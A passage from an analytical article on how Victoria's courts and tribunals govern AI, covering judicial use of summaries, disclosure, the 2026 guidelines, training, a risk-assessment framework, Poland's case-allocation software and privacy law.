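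The Commission recognised that rewriting for clarity can change a judgment's legal meaning. Its concern about comments is easier to understand when they are about the judge's reasoning. If a tool told the judge that the finding on negligence looked weak, the judge might change the result because of an argument that neither party had heard. But judges already discuss cases with their associates (the lawyers who work for them), and the Canadian Judicial Council does not regard consulting a colleague as delegating a decision. A better test would be whether the suggestion could change a finding or the outcome, whatever form it takes. English practice suggests how this might work. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court in London, described judges writing their judgments in the normal way and then using AI to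 suggest changes to anonymise them. The judge can accept or reject each suggestion.

Judges in New South Wales should not submit any part of a draft judgment to a GenAI program. This rule is easy to follow and protects unpublished judgments from leaking, but it also rules out a spelling check by a secure GenAI tool. The High Court was more open to editing. Chief Justice Gageler said in 2025 that the court planned to test closed AI programs that year to edit judgments that judges had written, not to generate them. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Chief justice not ready to scrap restrictive gen AI rule*, Chief Justice Bell of New South Wales has described his court's approach to GenAI as more cautious than that of other jurisdictions and is "unapologetic" about it. He gave the example of a recent tool that offered to find "another" reference when it had not supplied a first one.

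Courts abroad also disagree about whether judges should use AI for legal research. Guidance for judges in England and Wales advises against it, New Zealand's calls for extra care, and Utah's allows it. A Dutch judge went further and based his reasoning partly on ChatGPT's answers about the average price of electricity and the lifespan of solar panels. That would be hard to defend in Victoria, where the parties choose the evidence and can challenge each other's.

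### A worked example: the AI summary

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker sues her employer after falling from a loading dock. The judge's associate uses a court-approved tool to summarise the 3,000-page file in 12 pages, with footnotes linking to the documents. According to the summary, a supervisor had told the worker to stay off the dock.

The judge can use the summary straight away to find his way around the file. He has to read the supervisor's statement and compare it with the other evidence before the summary can inform his decision. The transcript shows that the supervisor admitted under cross-examination that he might have given the warning the day after the fall. The summary described the statement correctly, but a judge who relied on the summary could have made a serious mistake. Footnotes also cannot show him what the summary left out, so he still has to read or hear the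 evidence and submissions himself. He then decides which account to accept and bases his reasons on the evidence. If the summary suggests a point that neither side has argued, such as a breach of a safety regulation, he should raise it with both before relying on it.

Judges decide cases on the evidence and "not on the basis of summaries", as Niall said in the Law Institute of Victoria's podcast *Wired for Justice* (2026). This limits how much time a summary can save. The Supreme Court has been running pilots with judicial officers and staff. Niall's early impression, for which he gave no figures, was that AI helped people understand material and find it again later, but did not replace reading. He also advised against using AI for tasks that need a lot of checking afterwards.

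The summary's emphasis may still influence a judge who reads it first. The Commission warned of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output, and Niall acknowledged that a summary can make evidence seem less important by leaving it out. Lawyers' summaries are slanted too, but the other side sees them and can object, whereas people outside the judge's chambers may not know that an AI summary exists.

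### Should judges disclose their use of AI?

Victoria Legal Aid told the Commission that people must be able to contest any decision involving AI. The Law Institute of Victoria wanted courts to disclose their AI use to all court users. The Supreme Court opposed disclosure of supportive uses, arguing that a judge's reasons stand on their own and an appeal court can correct any error in them. The County Court took a similar view, while the Coroners Court would encourage judicial officers to disclose their AI use.

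There is no international consensus on whether judges should disclose their use of AI. New Zealand tells judges they do not need to disclose that they used a chatbot, whereas Colombia requires them to disclose how they used AI in a decision. UNESCO's draft guidelines would have judges put text from a chatbot in quotation marks and cite it. The New York City Bar Association's working group on AI thought that disclosure could help appeal courts review a decision.

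Under the Commission's approach, courts would publish an inventory of the AI tools available to judges. The Commission did not recommend disclosure in each case, reasoning that the parties have less need to know about AI if it only supports the judge and does not affect the outcome.

This reasoning assumes that the use was supportive, which a worried party would want to check. A judge can write a well-reasoned judgment and still overlook evidence that a summary omitted, and the losing side would not know to ask about the summary. The duty to notify people in the Commission's fourth principle does not resolve this problem, because the Commission did not say when a summary or a piece of research "materially" influences a decision. Unlike court users, judges also have no duty to identify AI-generated passages on request.

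Niall compares AI with a judge's associate. Judges do not tell the parties what they asked an associate to do, and people trust judges to make the decision themselves. In 2025 he had left open whether AI was more like an associate or like outside help with deciding the case. The comparison works reasonably well for proofreading but less well for summaries of disputed evidence, because an associate works under the judge's supervision and can explain why she left something out. A sensible compromise would be to give the parties any AI summary of disputed evidence that the judge intends to use, and let them correct it.

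The Commission was more willing to ask for openness within a judge's office. In New South Wales, judges should require their staff to disclose any use of GenAI for research, and staff must verify the results. The Supreme Court of Victoria thought such a rule unnecessary because judges and associates already speak frankly with each other. Under Recommendation 15, guidelines would only encourage staff to discuss their use of AI with their supervising judicial officer. That seems the minimum, because a judge cannot properly check an AI summary without knowing that AI wrote it.

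### Small claims

The Commission left open one possible exception to human decision-making, in online dispute resolution. Some overseas courts use AI in this process, where software helps the parties negotiate, suggests a result or produces a decision. Singapore is testing GenAI in its small claims system to translate documents, and may later use it to point people towards settlement options. Victoria's courts and VCAT do not use such tools.

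The Commission thought that courts and tribunals might in future consider using AI in decision-making for some matters, if developers sufficiently reduce the problems of inaccuracy, bias and opacity. Participants suggested small civil claims, such as consumer disputes, and numerous, simple cases that leave little room for discretion. The Commission advised "extreme caution" about any system that would suggest or make decisions affecting people's rights. Niall also expects that AI may one day help with low-value, high-volume claims.

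This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's other arguments. If a litigant needs a human judge to consider her case, she still needs one when she is claiming $800, which may be a lot of money to her. The best case for an exception is that someone with a small claim may be choosing between a quick automated answer and giving up. She could reasonably prefer the automated answer if she agreed to it and could take the matter to a person afterwards. The Commission did not set out conditions like these and left the safeguards for later.

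### From "no plans" to published guidelines

The Supreme Court told the inquiry it had "currently no plans" to issue AI guidelines for judicial officers. It expected to deal with most issues case by case, using procedural fairness and other common law principles. The Magistrates' Court agreed. VCAT was already preparing guidance for its members. At the time, the Supreme Court's only public statement on judges' own use of AI was a short passage in its 2024 guidelines for litigants, which said AI was not then used to make decisions or prepare reasons.

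The Commission argued that public guidelines would help people trust the courts and teach judges about the risks. By September 2025, Niall was saying that published guidelines, preferably national ones, would help courts be open about AI. In Recommendation 12 the Commission asked him to consider developing one set for all judicial officers in Victoria, in consultation with the heads of the other courts. The Supreme Court of Victoria published guidelines for its own judicial officers on 14 May 2026, the same day as its practice note for court users.

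Judicial officers of the court must not use GenAI for judicial decision-making. They may use AI to organise and locate case materials, produce summaries and chronologies, proofread, and help with legal research. These uses do not replace reading or listening to the evidence and submissions, or finding the facts. For case-related work, judges and staff may use only tools the court has approved.

Hall & Wilcox described these guidelines as explicitly implementing the Commission's recommendations. That is broadly right, but there are three differences:

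- The court banned GenAI from decision-making, whereas the Commission would ban all AI. A program that scores an offender's risk of reoffending may not generate any text, so it could fall outside the ban. Judges must still exercise their own judgment, and the court would have to approve the tool.
- The court listed permissible uses, against the Commission's advice. The list is short and gives judges useful examples, but it does not mention restructuring a draft or commenting on it, so the hardest cases remain unclear.
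- Judges should give their staff clear directions about using AI and about how much they must disclose. This is firmer than encouraging a conversation, but a judge could decide to require very little disclosure.

The County Court issued judicial guidelines in June 2026. According to Hall & Wilcox, they contain the same ban on using GenAI for decisions, the same examples of supportive use and the same warning that such uses do not replace reading, listening or fact-finding. Australasian Lawyer's *AI practice note, guidelines issued for Victorian County Court users, judicial officers* reported that judges may also only use court-approved tools.

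Victoria therefore has two closely matching sets of guidelines instead of the single set the Commission proposed. In Queensland, nine courts and tribunals have adopted the same guidelines for judicial officers, according to Hearsay, a legal journal. For VCAT, UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) lists only a practice note on GenAI and no guidelines for members. But the list also omits the County Court's judicial guidelines, so it may be incomplete.

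### Training judges

Judges need some understanding of how AI fails so that they can tell a useful summary from a misleading one. The Judicial College of Victoria, which educates the state's judicial officers, began its AI training in 2023 with a program called "ChatGPT: Being alert but not alarmed", according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission. It held a seminar on deepfakes with the County Court in 2024, and seminars on AI in evidence and the future of judging in 2025. The Supreme Court trains judges and their associates, and the County Court has held sessions on using AI safely. Training in the other courts was at various stages when the Commission reported.

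The commission recommends that the college continue and expand its training for judicial officers and VCAT members (Recommendation 24). It also recommends that the courts and VCAT train these officers and members, and their support staff, when they start and throughout their careers (Recommendation 25). The national *Guide to Judicial Conduct*, which is under review, should also include advice on GenAI.

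The college has since moved from general awareness towards practical skills. It scheduled an online program for judicial officers on 16 September 2026, covering how to write effective queries and test the answers, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*. The program did not include associates, who need those skills at least as much because they may produce the summaries.

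## How courts should choose, test and disclose AI tools

Victoria's courts began testing AI tools before they had an agreed way to choose them. The County Court, the Magistrates' Court and VCAT each ran its own trial of speech-to-text software, according to the Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals*. Only the Magistrates' Court trial has a published result. From 2024, about eight judicial officers used the tool to transcribe their own notes or recordings of hearings. About three of them (38%) found its accuracy unsatisfactory, and someone still had to identify the speakers.

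The County Court tested its tool in two criminal and two civil courtrooms, and planned to review the pilot after it ended in late 2025. VCAT tried live transcription, which could let its members read what people say as they speak. Neither appears to have published results.

The Coroners Court of Victoria investigates deaths, so its staff see a lot of distressing material. According to its website, its pilot began in 2023–24 with software to hide images that staff do not need to view. The court has since tested tools that write short case summaries for the media, build chronologies and look for gaps in the evidence. Chief Justice Niall said on the Law Institute of Victoria's podcast in March 2026 that AI also condenses witness statements into a report under set headings. He said reports so far suggested the pilot was "really successful", but gave no figures for errors, time saved or staff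 exposure to trauma.

The Supreme Court has been testing AI on completed cases to see whether it can summarise evidence and identify the competing arguments. Completed cases are a sensible place to start because a mistake cannot change the outcome and the court can compare the tool's work with the judgment. The court has not published the results.

### Who decides

The head of each court, and of VCAT, has legal authority over its business, but Court Services Victoria supplies the technology. A court that wants an AI tool may therefore need Court Services Victoria to buy, secure and maintain it. Court Services Victoria's representatives told Parliament's Public Accounts and Estimates Committee (2025) that it has around 2,800 staff, who support more than 550 judicial officers and VCAT members.

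Court Services Victoria set up an AI Working Group to coordinate this work. Most of its 17 members came from technology or business roles, although one was a VCAT member who hears planning cases. A technical team can count transcription errors but may not notice that a summary has left out a fact essential to a fair hearing. The Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation* describes the group as fairly junior, with limited power to make decisions and an unclear relationship to the courts' own committees.

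Until April 2024, a committee chaired by the Chief Justice advised the Courts Council on technology. It closed for financial reasons, weeks before the inquiry began. Under Recommendation 16, the council would establish a new technology and innovation committee with judicial officers, members from every court and VCAT, and technical, legal and policy expertise. The committee would report on risks and advise the council on what to buy. Under Recommendation 18, the head of each court and of VCAT would also appoint a judicial officer or VCAT member to lead on technology, with time away from hearings to do it. Singapore and New Zealand already have similar roles.

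The main objection to central control is that courts have different needs. A coroner investigates a death, while a magistrate may hear many short cases, and a tool that suits one may be useless to the other. The Commission accepted this and left the head of each court or tribunal to decide what to implement. Under Recommendation 17, the Courts Council would only promote coordination and consistency.

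This protects the courts' independence, but it means the committee could not stop three courts from each running their own transcription trial. It could at least get them to test the same tools on the same recordings, and they would learn more from that than they did from eight users in one court. Funding may be the harder problem, since the new committee would need a secretariat and judges' time, and its predecessor closed because of its cost.

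### From proposal to assessment

In Recommendation 23, the Commission proposes an AI assurance framework, a structured way for courts to assess a tool's risks and suitability before adopting it and again during use. Court Services Victoria would adapt a framework that the Victorian Government began piloting across its departments in 2025. The AI Working Group had already used the pilot version to assess Microsoft Copilot. VCAT's representatives thought the framework had the right questions, but said nobody had tested it in detail.

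Suppose the Coroners Court wants to adopt a tool that summarises witness statements, similar to the one Niall described. The details here are hypothetical.

The court first defines the tool's use, which is to summarise uncontested statements about how a person died, so that staff read less traumatic material and families get answers sooner. The tool will not suggest findings. The court should also ask whether something simpler would work, such as shorter police statements.

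It then works through the framework's risk questions. The Commission drafted 14 example questions, condensed here with the concerns they might raise about this tool.

| Principle | Questions about risk | Possible concern |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality and fairness | Could the tool produce biased results, considering who designed it, why, and on what data? Could it breach human rights law? | It may misread statements by people with limited English |
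| Accountability and independence | Could it affect judicial independence, or seem to? Could it be unclear who is responsible? | A summary may steer the coroner towards one explanation |
| Transparency and open justice | Could the court be unable to explain how it works? | The supplier may keep its methods secret |
| Contestability and procedural fairness | Could it undermine existing rights to challenge decisions? | A family may not know that a summary left out their concerns |
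| Privacy and data security | Could it affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information? | Statements contain medical and family details |
| Access to justice | Could it make services less accessible, create barriers to justice or conflict with Indigenous Data Sovereignty? | Some statements will concern First Nations people |
| Efficiency and effectiveness | Could it make services or outcomes worse? Could the estimated savings ignore some costs, including environmental ones? | Checking summaries may use up the time saved |
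| Human oversight and monitoring | Could it replace human help for court users? Could secrecy or complexity prevent monitoring? | The supplier may change the underlying model |

For every "yes" answer, the court considers how likely and how serious the harm would be, then rates the risk that remains after safeguards (the residual risk). Privacy risk might start high and fall to low if the tool runs on an isolated system. The risk of a missing fact might stay at medium, because a wrong finding about a death would be serious even if it were rare. Any medium or high rating requires a fuller assessment against all eight principles. Human rights and privacy impact assessments would accompany the framework.

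The first question usefully restores a detail that the Commission had cut from its principles, about who designed a tool and what data they used. But the framework would not prohibit any use, and each court would decide how much risk to accept. The Commission again preferred flexibility to a list of banned uses, partly because bans might intrude on judicial independence. The weakness is that each court would rate the risk of the tools it wants to use, and a low rating would let it skip the fuller assessment and the consultation that follows. The new committee could reduce this problem by checking a sample of low ratings.

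### Consultation, testing and approval

Because one risk is medium, Recommendation 21 requires the court to consult the people likely to be affected before it introduces the tool. They would include bereaved families, staff and First Nations organisations. The Coroners Court already has a court user group that could discuss AI regularly.

Representatives of the Judicial College worried that a duty to consult would compromise the courts' independence. They wanted a high threshold for consultation, such as a possible effect on someone's liberty. Under that threshold, bereaved families might not be consulted about this tool. Linking consultation to risk seems better, if the courts allow enough time for it. The Northern Community Legal Centre complained that the Magistrates' Court had given it 48 hours to comment on a review of pre-court forms in 2024.

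The next step is to test the tool on safe data. Court Services Victoria was developing an AI Proof of Concept Lab, separate from its network, that would use only test data. The Coroners Court could run the tool there on anonymised material from closed cases, while staff count omissions, invented details and remarks attributed to the wrong person. If a summary left out a neighbour's comment that the dead man had stopped taking his medication, the court might require a link from each paragraph to the original statements and flag any mention of medication for a person to read. A small live trial should follow, because tightly controlled tests can miss problems that appear in ordinary use.

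Testing whether a summary is right requires somebody to read the statements, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. The coroner has to consider the evidence anyway, so summaries are likely to be most useful to staff who need to know what a case is about without knowing everything in it. Hiding images avoids much of this problem, since someone organising a file seldom needs to see the photographs and the coroner can still open them.

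If the results are good enough, the committee advises the Courts Council, and the head of the Coroners Court decides whether to go ahead. The Commission prefers closed tools to public ones. A contract can require the supplier to keep court data in Victoria and not to train its models on that data. A tool built in-house gives the court the most control but may be expensive.

### The public inventory and what follows

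Under Recommendation 20, Court Services Victoria would coordinate a public inventory of AI tools and update it every year. It would cover administrative tools as well as those available to judges. Connecticut's courts publish a similar list, leaving out minimal-risk features such as email autocomplete.

The Supreme Court's representatives saw no need to disclose AI in administrative processes. The Commission wanted broad disclosure for now because public trust is low. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, only 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI systems. The entry for the coronial tool would do more for trust if it explained what the tool does, who checks it and how often it made mistakes in testing, because a product name alone would do little. People can also request some documents about courts' use of AI under freedom-of-information law, according to the Office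 of the Victorian Information Commissioner, but they need to know a tool exists before they can ask about it.

After adopting a tool, the court keeps monitoring it and repeats the assessment when something important changes. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the court should rerun the old test cases, since the new model may make different mistakes. AI products change so often that an annual update to the inventory could miss several versions.

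The Commission wrote little about retiring a tool, although it cited Canadian guidance that covers decommissioning. When it retires a tool, the Coroners Court would need to recover or delete its data, remove the tool from the current inventory and make sure staff can still do the work without it. It should also keep the assessment and test results so it can explain past cases if someone later questions them.

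### When AI influences a decision

Under Recommendation 22, courts should provide the notice and human oversight required by the fourth principle when AI makes or materially influences a decision. The notice should explain clearly how the court reached the decision, and the amount of oversight would depend on the context.

If the coronial tool only helps staff sort files, the court probably does not need to notify anyone. If a coroner relied on the tool's summary when deciding not to hold a public hearing, the family would have a strong case for being told. They should also be able to reach a named person who can recheck the statements. Someone else needs to monitor the whole system, because a tool that regularly omits the same kind of fact may appear reliable in any one case.

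The duty to explain is difficult to meet with current AI. The Commission advised courts to prefer systems that can generate reasons or a technical explanation, and to avoid those too complex or secret to explain. It also quoted Lyria Bennett Moses's warning that the reasons a chatbot gives do not reflect how it works. A court that preferred tools with fluent explanations might therefore choose the most persuasive tool instead of the most reliable. Test results and links to the evidence would be more useful to a family than the tool's own explanation.

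### Poland's case-allocation system

Whoever assigns cases to judges can influence a case by choosing who hears it, even though the task looks administrative. A random draw should prevent that. Poland's Ministry of Justice began using software for the draw in January 2018, according to the Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021). The foundation spent four years in court to win access to the algorithm. By then, the media had reported that the system had repeatedly assigned the same judge to politically sensitive trials of one person.

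According to DELab's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information*, Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the project had not achieved random and even allocation of cases to judges by the end of the audit. The Commission noted one instance in which the system gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others. A Polish court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether allocation by this system is compatible with the right to an independent tribunal. EU Law Radar reports that the questions concern the ministry's role in building the system and the fact that outsiders cannot see the source code or verify how it works.

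The political dispute is about who controls the draw. 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Poland's justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, citing IT specialists, said one person in the ministry had been able to determine who got which case. Under his changes, the software would still choose the judge who leads on a case, but a head of department in the court would select the other two. In Brussels Signal's *In Tusk's Poland, justice isn't blind* (2025), the official who had overseen the system's launch argued that drawing all three at random was a key safeguard, and that removing it gave the government control over judging. Without the code and a record of each draw, outsiders cannot easily check the minister's allegation or the official's defence.

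Software that assigns cases to judges may be simpler than most of what people now call AI, so a court that classed it as ordinary automation might never assess it. No Victorian court was using AI to manage cases when the Commission reported, but the Magistrates' Court saw potential in AI for scheduling and rostering. The Supreme Court argued against disclosing administrative AI on the grounds that it does not disclose its listing process now. Poland's experience is a good reason to reject that argument for any tool that affects which judge hears a case. Victoria has some protection because Court Services Victoria is independent of the government, but a private supplier could still keep the code secret.

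### Privacy and the right to challenge a decision

Victoria's privacy law sets out principles for how public bodies collect, use and disclose personal information. Courts and VCAT are exempt when they handle information in relation to their judicial functions, and the exemption extends to registry staff. In practice it covers much of the administration that supports judging, so it would probably cover the coronial tool. The courts are also exempt from the state's data security standards. Court data is at risk even without AI. In December 2023 Court Services Victoria discovered that hackers had got into an audiovisual network it managed and may have accessed recordings of hearings.

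The Information Commissioner wanted Parliament to limit the exemption to judicial work and apply the security standards to the courts. Court Services Victoria replied that judicial and administrative work cannot be clearly separated, and that registry staff would have to decide case by case which rules applied. The Commission considered the proposal too broad for its inquiry because it would affect all personal information, not only information entered into AI tools. It also worried that the Information Commissioner, who is part of the executive, might oversee judicial functions.

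Instead, under Recommendation 2, courts and VCAT would publicly state how their privacy and AI policies "seek to be consistent" with the privacy principles. People could then compare a court's conduct with its stated policies, but nobody outside the court would be given power to enforce them. England and Wales has a judicial panel that considers complaints about courts' handling of personal data. A similar panel in Victoria could provide a remedy without putting the executive in charge. The case for applying security standards seems stronger than the case for narrowing the whole exemption, because a network needs protection whether the files on it are judicial or administrative.

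It is also uncertain whether automated government decisions are open to judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful. In *Pintarich v Federal Commissioner of Taxation*, a majority of the Federal Court held that an automated letter from the tax office was not a reviewable decision under the relevant Commonwealth Act, because no mental process lay behind it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how organisations make decisions. The majority's view could encourage governments to automate decisions, since nobody could then challenge them under that Act.

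It is unclear how far *Pintarich* affects Victorian law. Parliament could provide that an automated decision counts as a decision, or require a person to justify it independently. The second option would do more for accountability because a court could ask that person for reasons. The Commission opposed unequal access to review but recommended only further consideration and monitoring. Human oversight would probably reduce the problem for the courts' own administrative decisions, but only if officers read the outputs before approving them.

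### Staff rules, training and public help

The assurance framework would apply when a court buys or builds a tool, while an AI policy would govern staff's daily use of AI. The Commission knew of no such policy in any Victorian court, VCAT or Court Services Victoria, although Court Services Victoria was writing one. The Victorian Government's rules for public servants do not apply to the courts, but Court Services Victoria had adopted parts of them. Under those rules, staff prefer approved tools to public ones and put only public information into tools their agency has not approved.

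Recommendation 19 would build the eight principles into the new policy. Staff would also need more specific guidance, such as a list that a registry officer could check quickly. Arizona's court administrators keep one showing which GenAI tools staff may use for everything, which they may use only for public content or for testing, and which they may not use at all.

The Commission recommended that Court Services Victoria keep developing staff training, at induction and when courts introduce a new tool (Recommendation 26). It also wanted registry staff who can help the public use the courts' AI systems, and resources about AI for people from diverse backgrounds (Recommendation 30). The Magistrates' Court's website already has a chatbot that answers common questions from the court's own information. It can transfer people to a staff member, but this is only useful if the staff member knows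 what the chatbot can get wrong.

### What the courts have done since February 2026

The courts have moved faster on rules for using AI than on how to choose it. The Supreme Court and County Court issued their practice notes and judicial guidelines within about four months of the report's tabling. The cross-court technology committee was still outstanding in June 2026, according to Hall & Wilcox. Court Services Victoria does not appear to have published an AI inventory or an assurance framework for the courts. The Coroners Court's web page about its pilot is a useful start on disclosure, but it covers only one court.

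The delay matters more now that judges in both courts may use only approved tools for their case-related work, because no common criteria for approving those tools are public yet. The *AI transparency statement* of the state's regulator of lawyers describes an assurance framework already in place, which shows that a small public body can move sooner. Niall, who chairs the Courts Council, told a forum of justice leaders that governance was the way to manage AI's risks (Neilson, 2026, *Senior judges refuse to be left behind on AI*). The council has the power to set up the committee.
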